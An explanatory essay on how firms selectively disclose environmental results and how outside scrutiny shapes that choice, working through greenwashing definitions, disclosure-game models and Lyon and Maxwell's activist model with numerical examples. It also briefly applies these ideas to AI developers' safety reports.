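# Selective disclosure by firms and how outside scrutiny limits it: environmental reporting and AI safety claims

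## What selective disclosure is, and what it is not

Selective disclosure is the practice of publishing true facts that make a firm look good while withholding those that would make it look worse. Economists and management scholars have studied it mostly in environmental reporting, where it is one of the things people mean by "greenwashing". Firms decide much of what they publish about their emissions, waste and water. AI companies have similar freedom over what they publish about the safety of their products, and the same ideas are relevant to them.

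The best-known example of selective disclosure comes from the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment systems as a sign of environmental progress. It had installed them on only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed to Alaska, where state law was stricter than anywhere else on its routes. Nothing in the claim was false, but a passenger who heard it would probably have assumed the whole fleet had the systems. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) took the example from a campaigners' list of the ten worst greenwashers of 2003 for *Greenwash*, which they believed to be the first economic analysis of the practice.

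Royal Caribbean and its critics disagreed about whether the missing fact was bad news. Collins (2003), in *Ocean activists target sewage dumping by Royal Caribbean 'sludge boats'*, reported that the campaign group Oceana wanted the company to stop discharging raw sewage more than three miles offshore, which was legal, and to put modern systems on its other ships. The company replied that Oceana had "seriously misrepresented" its practices. In May 2004 it gave way. Oceana's chief executive, Sharpless (2004), announced in *Victory!* that Royal Caribbean would equip its entire fleet, which he counted as 28 ships, not 26, and would audit the results and publish them. He conceded that the company did not credit the campaign. Twelve years later, according to Cruise Industry News' *Royal Caribbean Reducing Air and Water Emissions* (2016), the systems covered 82 percent of the company's berths. The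 share of ships covered would be lower if those still without the systems were the older and smaller ones.

### Two definitions

Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as the disclosure of positive information about a company's environmental or social performance, without full disclosure of the negative, "so as to create an overly positive corporate image". They assume that outsiders can verify any fact the firm publishes, so the firm can withhold information but cannot falsify it. In their model a firm has two activities, each of which succeeds or fails, and greenwash means reporting a success while hiding a failure. Every failure is equally bad for the firm, so the model does not distinguish between more and less serious omissions.

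In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, a 2016 study of company reporting in 45 countries, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou say a firm discloses selectively when it publishes figures for its minor environmental impacts and leaves out the damaging ones. They compare the share of relevant indicators that a firm reports with the share of its total environmental damage that those indicators cover. A firm can look open simply by publishing a lot of figures. Company environmental reports first appeared in 1989, as Marquis and Toffel note in the working-paper version, and by 2008 nearly all of the 100 largest companies in Japan and in Britain had issued one.

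Lyon and Maxwell's definition depends on whether news is good or bad, and the definition of Marquis, Toffel and Zhou depends on how much it matters. The two often cover the same cases, but not always. Marquis and Toffel describe a mining company that reports most of its pollution of air, land and water but omits the worst pollutants in its industry, such as arsenic and cyanide. It is hard to call this company a greenwasher in Lyon and Maxwell's sense, because it has published plenty of bad news and perhaps no good news. But it has plainly reported minor facts in place of major ones. Conversely, a firm that publishes a large, genuine cut in its main pollutant and keeps quiet about a small spill is greenwashing by Lyon and Maxwell's definition, although it has told outsiders most of what they need to know.

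Lyon and Maxwell knew that some environmental attributes matter more than others. They cite a 2007 study by the marketing firm TerraChoice of 1,018 products in American and Canadian shops. The most common fault, found on 57 percent of the products, was a "hidden tradeoff," in which a label praises one green attribute, such as recycled content, and ignores others that might matter more. Lyon and Maxwell's formal model leaves out these differences in importance, presumably because they make the mathematics harder.

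Delmas and Burbano (2011) offer a rival definition of greenwashing that requires no omission, only poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about it. Lyon and Montgomery (2015), in *The Means and End of Greenwash*, object that this presumes someone can add up everything a firm does and judge the total good or bad. For Royal Caribbean, that would mean judging the whole company, including its fuel and bilge water. Showing that its wastewater claim was selective requires only knowing how many ships the claim covered.

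### Hard cases

A steelmaker that reports only its greenhouse gas emissions is not being selective by Marquis and Toffel's measure, even though it leaves most of its indicators blank, because those emissions are the dominant environmental harm in steelmaking. Lyon and Maxwell's answer would depend on what the figure shows. If it is embarrassing, the firm has volunteered bad news. If it shows a welcome fall, and the managers also know about a toxic leak into a river, then reporting the fall without the leak is greenwash, however small the leak.

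Reporting only carbon emissions can be a form of selective disclosure. The appendix by Marquis, Toffel and Zhou describes an imaginary company that causes $300,000 of damage from greenhouse gases and $700,000 from arsenic released into waterways. If it reports only the greenhouse gases, it covers half of its indicators but 30 percent of its damage, so it counts as selective. Readers need an estimate of what else a firm emits to judge this kind of report.

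For Lyon and Maxwell, a firm whose results are all good has nothing to hide and good reason to publish, so it is not a greenwasher however much it boasts. The measure used by Marquis, Toffel and Zhou can misjudge such a firm. It relies on Trucost, a data company that estimates each firm's emissions from its revenue and the typical pollution of its industries. If a firm is cleaner than its rivals on everything but publishes only its minor indicators, perhaps because they were cheaper to collect, it will look selective even though the missing figures would have flattered it. Anyone who works from published reports alone runs this risk.

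In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the campaigner leaves alone a firm that reports nothing, because the firm has made no claim to be virtuous. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou's measure gives such a firm a score of zero, the same as a firm that reports everything. Marquis and Toffel defend this in a footnote on the ground that neither firm misrepresents itself, though they allow that outsiders might draw different conclusions from the two. Leaving silent firms out of the definition seems right, since selective disclosure creates an impression from partial facts and a silent firm creates none. But the silent firm may be the dirtiest of all, so its exclusion is not evidence of good conduct.

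The literature is least settled on omission by inattention. Lyon and Maxwell assume that managers know their own results only with probability θ, the firm's informedness, and they count a failure as greenwash only if the manager knew of it and withheld it. This makes greenwash hard to prove afterwards, because when a failure comes to light years later, outsiders learn that it happened but not whether the manager knew of it at the time of the report. A firm can also escape the charge by never measuring its results. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou's score, by contrast, is the same whether the gap is deliberate or careless.

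Lyon and Montgomery argue that greenwashing "need not be deliberate", because readers may infer too much even from a carefully worded statement. *The Many Shades of Greenwashing*, from Smith School of Business, describes the "Accidental Greenwasher", a firm that believes it is being open but does not know about a polluter in its own supply chain. It makes sense to separate whether a report misleads from whether the firm is to blame. A lopsided report misleads its readers whatever the motive, and outsiders can often detect that it is lopsided. Blaming the firm requires evidence of what it knew, which usually only the firm has.

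### Lying, images, promises and modesty

Selective disclosure is different from lying. Volkswagen's falsification of vehicle emissions data, which Cutter Consortium's *Do Corporate Environmental Disclosures Lead Innovation* lists under greenwashing, was a false statement, so Lyon and Maxwell's model does not cover it. They also reject the dictionary's use of "disinformation" to define greenwashing, because the typical complaint concerns true statements out of context. A checker can catch a false figure by measuring the same thing again, but can catch an omission only by knowing that there was something else to measure.

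Lyon and Maxwell's 2011 definition of greenwash leaves out image advertising, which contains no fact to check. They exclude BP's green flower logo and a General Electric television advertisement with scantily clad coal miners, though they admit that such advertising also gives people too favourable a view. Four years later, Lyon and Montgomery criticised the definition for missing vague claims and visual imagery, such as Mazda's use of Dr. Seuss's Lorax to promote its engines and a Shell picture of flowers growing out of a smokestack. They prefer to treat greenwash as an umbrella term that includes selective disclosure. Their broader term may well suit the public better, but the 2011 definition is easier to use when studying whether outside attention changes what firms report, because researchers can count omitted figures.

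Lyon and Montgomery also distinguish selective disclosure from what organisation theorists call decoupling, in which a firm makes a promise and does not carry it out. An example would be an environmental department with no staff and no influence. Decoupling deceives people without leaving hard evidence out of a report, and the remedy is to check the firm's conduct against its promise.

Some firms make their environmental record look worse than it is. Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, say the literature had covered firms that exaggerate, disclose fully or stay silent. They add a fourth option, "brownwashing", in which a firm's own communications understate its environmental achievements. Firms usually do this because shareholders may see green spending as money taken from profits. Kim and Lyon expect firms to play up their record when they are growing and need permits from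 regulators, and to play it down when profits are low and investors are restless. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) defines a related practice, "greenhushing", as deliberate silence about strong performance, often from fear that any claim will invite an accusation of greenwashing. It cites a World Economic Forum report that nearly a quarter of 1,200 companies kept quiet about their science-based emission targets. Like selective disclosure, both practices hold something back, but they leave outsiders with too low an opinion of the firm.

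### Who does the checking

Scrutiny in this literature means attention from outsiders who can find what a firm left out and penalise it. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm has two activities and faces a single activist. If the firm reports a success without accounting for both activities, the activist investigates, and with some probability finds the hidden failure and mounts a campaign, such as a consumer boycott. Marquis and Toffel include a wider range of outsiders: environmental groups, the local press, citizens with the legal freedom to criticise companies, and foreign stock exchanges whose listing rules accustom managers to openness. Regulators also police misleading claims in some countries, and rating firms and auditors examine companies for a fee.

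Several of these appeared in the Royal Caribbean case. The Green Life, a small Boston group, put the company on its list. Sheldon Rampton reported at the time that the reasons included the company giving itself an environmental award. Oceana collected pledges from almost 90,000 people not to take a cruise. According to Breaking Travel News' *Oceana say Royal Caribbean must fix water treatment facilities*, the pledge also called for independent monitoring. Without it, the public would have had only the company's word that the new equipment worked. Alaska's legislators required the equipment itself and did not address the advertising.

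### What AI developers publish

Companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish several kinds of document about safety. A safety evaluation tests a model for harmful capabilities or tendencies, such as giving real help to someone planning a cyberattack or deceiving its users. Developers report the results in a system card, also called a model card, which usually comes out with the model and also describes its risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy in which the developer names the risks it will test for, sets thresholds of dangerous capability, and states what it will do if a model crosses one. An incident report describes something that has gone wrong, such as a security breach or serious misuse.

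Both definitions apply to test results and incidents, because a developer can publish or withhold these facts. A developer might report a reassuring result and omit a worrying one, or fill a system card with minor tests and leave out the most important one. A framework consists largely of promises, and breaking one is closer to decoupling, though the developer's later account of how well it kept them can be selective.

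Selective disclosure can also occur within a single result. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, describes a model that answers 83 of 100 test questions correctly. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 percent, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. A developer that reported the two scores without the interval would mislead readers with accurate figures. According to the post, evaluators include developers, third-party testers, government agencies and independent researchers, and all of them should declare their interests. A developer testing its own model is not an outside evaluator, however good its tests are.

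The same post recommends "selective disclosure", but means something different by it. Evaluators should withhold details that could help an attacker, such as working methods for getting round a model's safeguards, and should keep some test questions private so that later models do not train on them. They should still describe how they built and validated any dataset they cannot release. They should decide what to withhold by the danger of the detail or the damage to the test, not by how the result reflects on the developer. But when a result is both dangerous and embarrassing, only someone who has seen it can judge why the developer withheld it.

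## Why silence does not always reveal bad news

When a firm withholds a result, outsiders can infer that it is probably bad, because the firm would presumably have published a good one. Around 1980, economists found that under certain conditions this inference pushes firms to publish everything, including bad news, a process they call unravelling. If unravelling happened everywhere, there would be no selective disclosure and little need for laws that require environmental reporting.

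### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a seller whose boxes can hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may not lie about the number, but he may leave a box unlabelled or write something vague, such as "at least three". Buyers know that he knows the number. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples would have said so. "At least six" should mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by claiming at least seven. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best to print the true number.

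Grossman deliberately chose a hard case. When many sellers compete, the good ones want to distinguish themselves from the bad ones. Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never deal with the same buyers again and so has the strongest reason to mislead them, but even this seller ends up telling the truth.

Suppose firms range evenly in environmental quality from 0 to 100, outsiders value each firm at their best estimate of its quality, and managers want the highest valuation they can get. If every firm kept quiet, outsiders would value each at 50, the average, and every firm above 50 would gain by publishing its quality. The silent firms would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. The next average is 12.5, then 6.25. After seven rounds only firms below 0.8 are still silent, and the process continues toward zero. These rounds are steps of reasoning, so a manager who expects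 outsiders to follow them will publish at once.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal several facts about a product but not misreport them. His proof does not go round by round. Any firm can secure a valuation equal to its true quality by publishing, so no firm is valued below its quality. Rational outsiders are right on average, so the average valuation must equal the average quality, which is 50. If any firm were valued above its quality, the average would exceed 50, so every firm must be valued at its true quality.

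The argument rests on several premises:

- Outsiders can verify what a firm publishes, and publishing is free.
- Outsiders know that the firm has the information.
- Outsiders assume the worst of silence.
- The firm cares what outsiders think of it.

Milgrom admitted that his version of the second premise was extreme, because his buyer can check even the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, added that the audience must be strategically sophisticated and understand the relevant facts and the firm's preferences. Without such an audience, competition between interested parties does not generally reveal all the information, although it can help when their interests are sharply opposed.

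Buyers cannot verify much of what firms say. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can check this because nobody can say what "best" means, and explaining the doctor's real contribution to the study of ulcers might take four years of medical training. For goods whose quality cannot be verified, Grossman's remedy is a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers are then suspicious of anything less than a full warranty. Environmental claims rarely come with anything like a warranty, and a firm that says it cares about the planet has disclosed nothing that could start the unravelling.

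For silence to reveal bad news, the firm also has to care what outsiders think, and outsiders have to act on what they learn. Milgrom's game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman reports nothing useful. He dismissed it as unnatural because a buyer who received precise information would use it. It may be more plausible for a firm that sells components to other firms that never ask about its emissions.

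### When disclosure costs something

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. As Zhu presents the model in lecture slides, disclosure lowers the firm's value by a fixed "proprietary cost", and the manager withholds any result at or below some threshold. The cost is usually interpreted as the harm from rivals learning something they can use. Verrecchia's prices also include an allowance for risk, but the logic is the same without it.

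Let disclosure cost 10 for the firms ranging from 0 to 100, and call the threshold t. Silent firms lie between 0 and t, so outsiders value them at t/2. A firm exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20.

A firm at 20 gets 10 whether it publishes or stays silent. A firm at 30 publishes because it nets 20 instead of 10. Firms below 20 stay silent, since even a firm at 15 would net only 5 by publishing. In this example the threshold is always twice the cost of publishing, and at a cost of 50 no firm publishes.

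Silence is still bad news here, because outsiders know that a silent firm is below 20 and value it at 10 instead of 50. But they cannot tell a firm at 2 from a firm at 18.

Verrecchia found in 1990 that more precise information lowers the disclosure threshold, because withholding it does the firm more harm (summarised in Richarson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*). A firm with continuous monitors on its chimneys should therefore find it harder to keep quiet than one with a rough annual estimate, provided that outsiders know about the monitors.

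The cost of disclosure is probably not the main reason for gaps in environmental reports. A firm that already has a figure can put it on a website for almost nothing. Some figures might let a rival work out how a plant runs, but a cost equal to a tenth of the whole range of quality seems high for most of them. The expense of collecting a figure can still leave gaps, because a firm that has not collected it has nothing to disclose.

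### When the firm may not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as an annual earnings forecast, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Verrecchia's cost does not explain this. Economists take from Dye the explanation that investors are unsure whether the manager has a forecast. A manager can prove a result by publishing it but cannot prove ignorance, so investors cannot tell managers withholding bad news from those with no news. Milgrom had mentioned this explanation in 1981 but did not explore it.

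Take the same firms, and suppose outsiders think that half of them know their own quality. Of every 100 firms, 50 are uninformed. They have to be silent, and their average quality is 50. The other 50 are informed, and those below the threshold t choose silence. There are t/2 of them, and their average quality is t/2. Outsiders value silence at the average over both groups, and the firm at the threshold must be indifferent between that and its own quality:

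(50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) / (50 + t/2) = t.

This simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is about 41.4. An informed firm at 40 therefore stays silent, and outsiders slightly overestimate it. If 90 percent of firms are informed, there are 10 uninformed firms and 0.9t silent informed ones, and the same steps give a threshold of about 24.

In general, if θ is the probability that a firm is informed and s is the square root of 1 − θ, the threshold is 100 × s/(1 + s). The share of all firms that stay silent is s.

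| Share of firms informed | Informed firms stay silent below | Share of all firms silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 33.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 24.0 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9.1 | 10% | 90% |

Even a little doubt about whether a firm knows its results lets some firms hide poor ones. When 99 firms in 100 know their results, nine in ten silent firms are hiding something, yet informed firms with results below 9 still benefit from staying silent. When 90 percent are informed, outsiders should think a silent firm is more likely than not hiding a poor result. They still cannot treat it as the worst firm possible, because it might not know its results.

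Honest firms with no results to publish are undervalued as a result. When half of firms are informed, an uninformed firm has an average quality of 50, but outsiders value it at 41.4. Informed firms are valued at 58.6 on average, because they publish good results and hide bad ones. A firm therefore benefits from knowing its results while outsiders believe that it might not. The last section noted that a firm can escape a charge of greenwash by never measuring, but in this model it gets a higher average valuation by measuring in secret.

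Outsiders can sometimes tell afterwards that a firm concealed bad news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. A manager who then reveals that things are not as bad as investors fear must have known earlier. Suppose that half of firms are informed, and outsiders discover that a silent firm's quality is below 30. Their estimate drops from 41 to below 25, so an informed firm at 25 now gains by publishing. Publishing shows that it already had the figure, unless it could have measured its quality in the meantime. An informed firm at 5 still stays silent, so this test catches moderate offenders but misses the worst.

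### How sceptical people are

The cost and uncertainty models assume that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Disclosure was free and had to be truthful, and receivers knew that the sender had seen the number, so unravelling should have been complete and receivers should have guessed 1 whenever the sender stayed silent.

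In a laboratory experiment by Jin and colleagues, senders revealed the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to guess, and on average those expectations were accurate. Senders withheld numbers because it was profitable, as many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, both in their guesses and in the beliefs they stated. This held in the absence of repeated feedback. Buyers and investors seldom get such feedback about hidden environmental results, so their position seems closer to the laboratory condition without it. The public may learn about a leak years later or never.

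Suppose, in the example of firms worth 0 to 100, that a quarter of outsiders take silence at face value and value a silent firm at 50, while the rest reason correctly. Suppose also that a firm's valuation is the average of all their opinions. Firms below a threshold t then stay silent, where t = 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × t/2, which gives t = 20. A disclosure cost of 10 would produce the same threshold, but here disclosure is free and every firm is informed. If only a tenth of outsiders are naive, firms below about 9 stay silent.

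A well-known field study by Alan Mathios, published in 2000, found similar evidence in American supermarkets. He compared salad dressings before and after a federal law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings carried a label and most of the fattier ones did not, as unravelling predicts. But the unravelling was incomplete, since the unlabelled dressings still varied a good deal in fat content. After the law, the fattiest of them lost market share. If shoppers had already assumed the worst of every unlabelled bottle, the new labels should not have hurt any of them. The labels may also have made shoppers think more about fat, which would account for some of the loss.

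Studies of environmental reporting conflict on whether cleaner or dirtier firms disclose more. Lyon and Maxwell note that standard disclosure models predict more disclosure from firms that are more likely to have good results. Clarkson and colleagues (2008) found that firms with lower toxic emissions disclose more, but Patten (2002) and Cho and Patten (2007) found the opposite. Lyon and Maxwell think the models leave out pressure from campaigners and regulators, which falls hardest on dirty firms.

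Outsiders can also be too suspicious. Assuming the worst works only if they know how a firm wants to be seen, as Milgrom and Roberts required. Firms that practise brownwashing or greenhushing hide good results, and the more such firms there are, the less outsiders can conclude from silence.

### Several results at once

Selective disclosure usually requires at least two results, because a firm with only one can only publish it or withhold it. Lyon and Maxwell based their account of selective disclosure on a 2003 model by Hyun Song Shin, in which a firm's performance has several dimensions and outsiders do not know which of them the manager has information about. *Not Only What But also When* notes that the manager in Shin's model decides what to disclose but not when.

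In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm has two activities. If there is no penalty for partial disclosure, the manager publishes every known success and keeps quiet about every known failure. Suppose that each activity succeeds half the time and that θ, the chance that the manager learns an activity's outcome, is also one half. Each activity is then equally likely to be a known success, a known failure, an unknown success or an unknown failure. The manager publishes only known successes, so when the firm says nothing about an activity, three equally likely cases remain, and one of them is a success. Outsiders therefore put the chance of success at a third. A firm that publishes one success and hides one failure gets credit for 1.33 successes when it has one. If the manager learns each outcome 90 percent of the time, the credit for the unreported activity falls to about 0.09.

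A firm cannot hide bad results merely because it has several activities to report on. If outsiders know that the manager has learned every outcome, they count each missing figure as a failure, and the firm gains nothing by leaving it out. But outsiders may not know which outcomes the manager has learned, and disclosing one does not settle the question for the others. When a firm publishes its carbon emissions, outsiders learn that it measured them, but not whether it tested the river. A missing figure is therefore less damning than it might look, even when the firm publishes others.

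Firms may also disclose only part of what they know when their audience is rational but has limited attention. Milgrom showed that if a salesman has N facts and the buyer can absorb only k of them, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k best and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a firm has five scores, drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 100, and room to report two. It reports 90 and 70. Outsiders estimate each missing score at 35, halfway between 0 and 70, and the total at 265. But the same report could come from a firm whose other scores are 40, 20 and 10, for a true total of 230, or from one whose other scores are 65, 60 and 50, for a true total of 335. The buyer in Milgrom's model knows how many facts there are, and a reader who does not know that cannot make even a rough estimate.

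Reporting programmes can let companies choose what to disclose. Under the American government's voluntary greenhouse gas programme, set up by a 1992 law, a company could report on single projects or on its emissions as a whole. Lyon and Maxwell cite research by Kim and Lyon on electric utilities from 1995 to 2003, which found that participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and that utilities outside the programme cut their emissions. An outsider who assumed that the silent companies were doing worse would have been wrong.

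Even when the whole audience is rational, firms can disclose selectively if publishing is costly, if they may not know their results, or if readers can take in only some of the results. Of these conditions, only uncertainty about what firms know leads outsiders to overrate, as a group, the firms that hide results. When publishing costs 10, the firms that hide average 10 and outsiders value them at 10. When half of firms know their results, those that hide a result average about 21 but outsiders value them at 41, and in this example the valuation is always double the true average. Naive readers make the overrating worse, but it occurs without them.

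Outsiders should therefore ask that firms be required to list everything they have measured, even without the results. The list would remove doubt about whether a firm has a result, so outsiders could treat any unpublished result as one the firm chose to withhold, and the unravelling could start again. An AI developer could provide the same kind of list for its safety tests.

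## How the threat of exposure changes what a firm discloses

In the models of Grossman, Milgrom, Verrecchia and Dye, outsiders value a firm less if it stays silent, but nobody investigates or punishes it for withholding bad news. Campaigners do both, and they are often hardest on companies that claim to be virtuous. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists staged a "Greenwash Academy Awards" and gave the prize for best greenwash to BP, whose "Beyond Petroleum" campaign promoted its renewable energy without mentioning its oil exploration. Exxon, which had loudly questioned climate change for years, attracted less attention. Lyon and Maxwell built their model around this pattern, so their activist punishes a firm for disclosing only part of its record but not for merely having a bad one. They also cite a 2005 study by Peloza, in which many managers in charge of corporate social responsibility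 said in interviews that they did little or nothing to promote their good deeds because they feared looking self-serving.

### The model

A firm has two activities. Each one either succeeds, with probability r, and adds u to the firm's value, or fails and adds a smaller amount d. Before the results become public, the manager learns the result of each activity with probability θ, the firm's informedness, and decides what to publish. Outsiders know r and θ but not what the manager has learned. The manager wants the highest share price at that moment, perhaps because a bonus depends on it. Investors set the price at the firm's expected value, allowing for the possibility that the manager is hiding something.

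The activist investigates any firm that reports a success without accounting for both activities. If the firm is hiding a failure, the activist exposes it with probability α, and the campaign that follows costs the firm P. The expected penalty for a half-truth is therefore αP. The most that a firm could gain from one is u − d, which it would get if investors felt certain that the missing result was a success. Lyon and Maxwell compare the two in a single ratio:

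η = αP / (u − d).

η is 0.5 if a campaign would cost the firm five times u − d and has a 10 percent chance of happening, or if it would cost u − d and has a 50 percent chance. In the examples below, u is 1 and d is 0, so η equals the expected penalty.

### Why only the mixed record matters

The manager can be in one of six positions when it is time to report. The table shows how often each occurs when r and θ are both one half.

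| What the manager knows | How often | What the manager publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | Nothing |
| One success | 25% | The success |
| One failure | 25% | Nothing |
| Two successes | 6.25% | Both |
| Two failures | 6.25% | Nothing |
| One success and one failure | 12.5% | Depends on the expected penalty |

The activist's threat makes no difference in the first five rows. A manager who knows only good news publishes it and has nothing to fear from an investigation. A manager who knows only bad news stays silent, and the activist does not pursue silent firms. Only a manager with a mixed record has a real choice, and can publish both results, the success alone, or neither. Publishing the failure alone is never worthwhile, because Lyon and Maxwell assume that investors who see a reported failure treat any missing result as a failure too.

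### A firm that succeeds half the time

Suppose r and θ are both one half and the manager has one success and one failure. If the manager publishes both results, the firm is worth 1. If the manager publishes only the success, investors value it at 1 and the unreported activity at a third, as in the earlier example without penalties, so the firm is worth 1.33 minus the expected penalty. If the manager publishes nothing, the firm is worth only 0.67, a third for each activity. The manager therefore hides the failure as long as the expected penalty is below a third.

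Full openness is stable only when the expected penalty is at least 0.5, not as soon as it passes a third, because investors' expectations change too. If investors believed that firms with mixed records always published both results, they would take a missing result to mean that the manager did not know it, and would credit it at one half. Hiding a failure would then gain the firm 0.5, so a smaller expected penalty would not deter it.

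When the expected penalty is between a third and a half, the manager can't settle on always hiding a failure or always disclosing it, because hiding is worth the risk only if investors expect openness. In Lyon and Maxwell's solution, the manager hides the failure some of the time. At an expected penalty of 0.4, a firm like this hides it in exactly half of cases. Outsiders would see apparently identical firms behave differently.

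### A firm that succeeds nine times in ten

If r rises to 0.9 and θ stays at one half, full disclosure of a mixed record is still worth 1, but silence is worth 1.64 because investors think so well of the firm. Publishing the success alone is worth 1.82 minus the expected penalty. Since silence is worth more than full disclosure, the manager chooses between silence and publishing the success alone, and silence is better when the expected penalty exceeds about 0.18.

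Once firms with mixed records join the silent group, investors value a silent firm slightly less, at 1.55. Investors also trust a lone reported success more, and value the firm that reports it at 1.9. Silence is therefore stable only when the expected penalty exceeds the difference, about 0.35. When the expected penalty is between 0.18 and 0.35, the manager sometimes tells the half-truth and sometimes says nothing.

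Greater pressure never makes a firm open about its results if everyone already expects it to succeed. Disclosing a failure would hurt it too much, and a success that people already expect is barely worth announcing.

### The dividing line

To see which firms open up and which go quiet, suppose the penalty is high enough to rule out half-truths. The manager with a mixed record compares full disclosure, worth 1, with silence, worth 2q, where q is the chance that an unreported activity is a success:

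q = r(1 − θ) / (1 − rθ).

Silence is better when q is above one half, and a little algebra turns that into

r > 1 / (2 − θ).

When the manager learns half of the results (θ = 1/2), the dividing line is a success rate of two thirds. Lyon and Maxwell call firms above it "uninformed greens" and firms below it "informed browns". The labels can mislead, since a firm that succeeds 60 percent of the time then counts as an informed brown.

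The same q determines how large the penalty must be to start deterring half-truths. Before the penalty, a half-truth is worth 1 + q, which is q more than full disclosure and 1 − q more than silence. The manager always tells the half-truth if the expected penalty is below the smaller of q and 1 − q. The smaller of the two is never more than one half, so at η = 0.5 no type of firm discloses selectively every time it has a mixed record. The table applies Lyon and Maxwell's formulas to five kinds of firm, with θ at one half.

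| Chance that an activity succeeds | Always selective if the expected penalty is below | Never selective if it is above | What the firm does instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 | Publishes both results |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Publishes both results |
| 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | On the line, indifferent |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.53 | Publishes nothing |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.35 | Publishes nothing |

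Firms with middling reputations are the hardest to deter from selective disclosure, because reporting a success still improves their image and admitting a failure would damage it.

Proposition 1 in the paper describes how disclosure changes with the expected penalty, η. With no penalty, every firm with a mixed record is selective. When η is between 0 and one half, firms fall into five bands according to r. For example, when η is 0.3 and θ is one half, firms with r below 0.30 are fully open, and those between 0.30 and 0.46 are sometimes open and sometimes selective. Firms between 0.46 and 0.82 are always selective, those between 0.82 and 0.92 are sometimes selective and sometimes silent, and the rest are always silent. When η is between one half and 1, some firms are still selective some of the time. Once η reaches 1, no firm is selective, and each firm with a mixed record is either fully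 open or silent, depending on which side of the dividing line it falls.

According to Proposition 2, a higher expected penalty always makes greenwashing less common. It also makes informed browns at least as likely as before to disclose fully, and uninformed greens at least as likely as before to say nothing.

### Less greenwashing, and sometimes less information

Pressure can therefore reduce the total amount that firms publish, though only modestly in the examples. The firm that succeeds half the time publishes 0.5 results on average when it is selective and 0.625 when pressure makes it open. The firm that succeeds nine times in ten publishes 0.9 on average when it is selective and 0.855 when pressure makes it silent. This fall is small because such a successful firm has a mixed record less than 5 percent of the time. In an industry of these two types, total disclosure would fall only if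 the more successful firms outnumbered the others by nearly three to one.

Counting results is a crude way to measure what the public loses, because silence can mislead investors less than a half-truth does. When the better firm has a mixed record, its known results are worth 1, but investors value it at 1.82 if it tells the half-truth and at 1.55 if it says nothing. The switch to silence also hurts honest firms that have no results to report, because investors value them at 1.55 instead of 1.64.

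Lyon and Maxwell use the model to explain the conflicting evidence on whether cleaner or dirtier firms disclose more. Cleaner firms have more successes to announce, but they are more likely to keep quiet when their record is mixed. Suppose the expected penalty is 1 and θ is one half. A firm with r of 0.66 is just below the threshold for keeping quiet about a mixed record, and publishes 0.77 results on average. A firm with r of 0.68 is just above the threshold and publishes 0.57. Above the threshold, a firm publishes as much as the one at 0.66 only if r is at least about 0.84. Researchers who compare performance with disclosure but ignore the pressure each firm is under could find that cleaner firms disclose more, that they disclose less, or that there is no relationship.

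The paper therefore advises campaigners who want more disclosure to target firms that are likely to have bad news and to know it. Targeting good firms that know little about their own impacts may only lead them to disclose less.

### Making firms know their own results

An environmental management system is a set of procedures a firm uses to track its environmental impacts and consider them in daily decisions. The best-known standard is ISO 14001. In the model, adopting such a system raises θ, which strongly affects firms under pressure.

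The firm that succeeds half the time and faces an expected penalty of 0.4 hides the failure in half of its mixed records when θ is 0.5. When θ is 0.9, it does so in about 6 percent of them, because investors then suspect that any missing result is a failure. The effect on the better firm is larger. With an expected penalty of 1 and θ at 0.5, it discloses nothing about a mixed record. Raising θ to 0.9 moves the dividing line from 0.67 to 0.91, just above the firm's r of 0.9, so the firm publishes both results. Under Lyon and Maxwell's Proposition 5, every firm with a mixed record becomes fully open as θ approaches 1.

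Firms with only bad news do not respond this way. As long as θ is below 1, they stay silent, because the activist never punishes silence. Even when θ is 0.9, a firm with two known failures and r of one half is worth 0.18 if it stays silent and 0 if it discloses them. A good management system therefore mainly reduces half-truths.

The firm gains nothing in the model by adopting such a system. Investors are right on average, so before any results arrive the firm is worth 2r whatever θ is. The firm in the last section that measured its quality secretly did gain, but only because outsiders had not adjusted their beliefs. A certified system is usually public, so outsiders can adjust. After a failure, the manager would prefer not to have the system, because silence about two failures is worth 0.67 when θ is 0.5 and only 0.18 when it is 0.9. Lyon and Maxwell cite a 2000 study by Delmas, which found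 that many American firms did not adopt ISO 14001 because they wanted to limit public access to information about their environmental performance.

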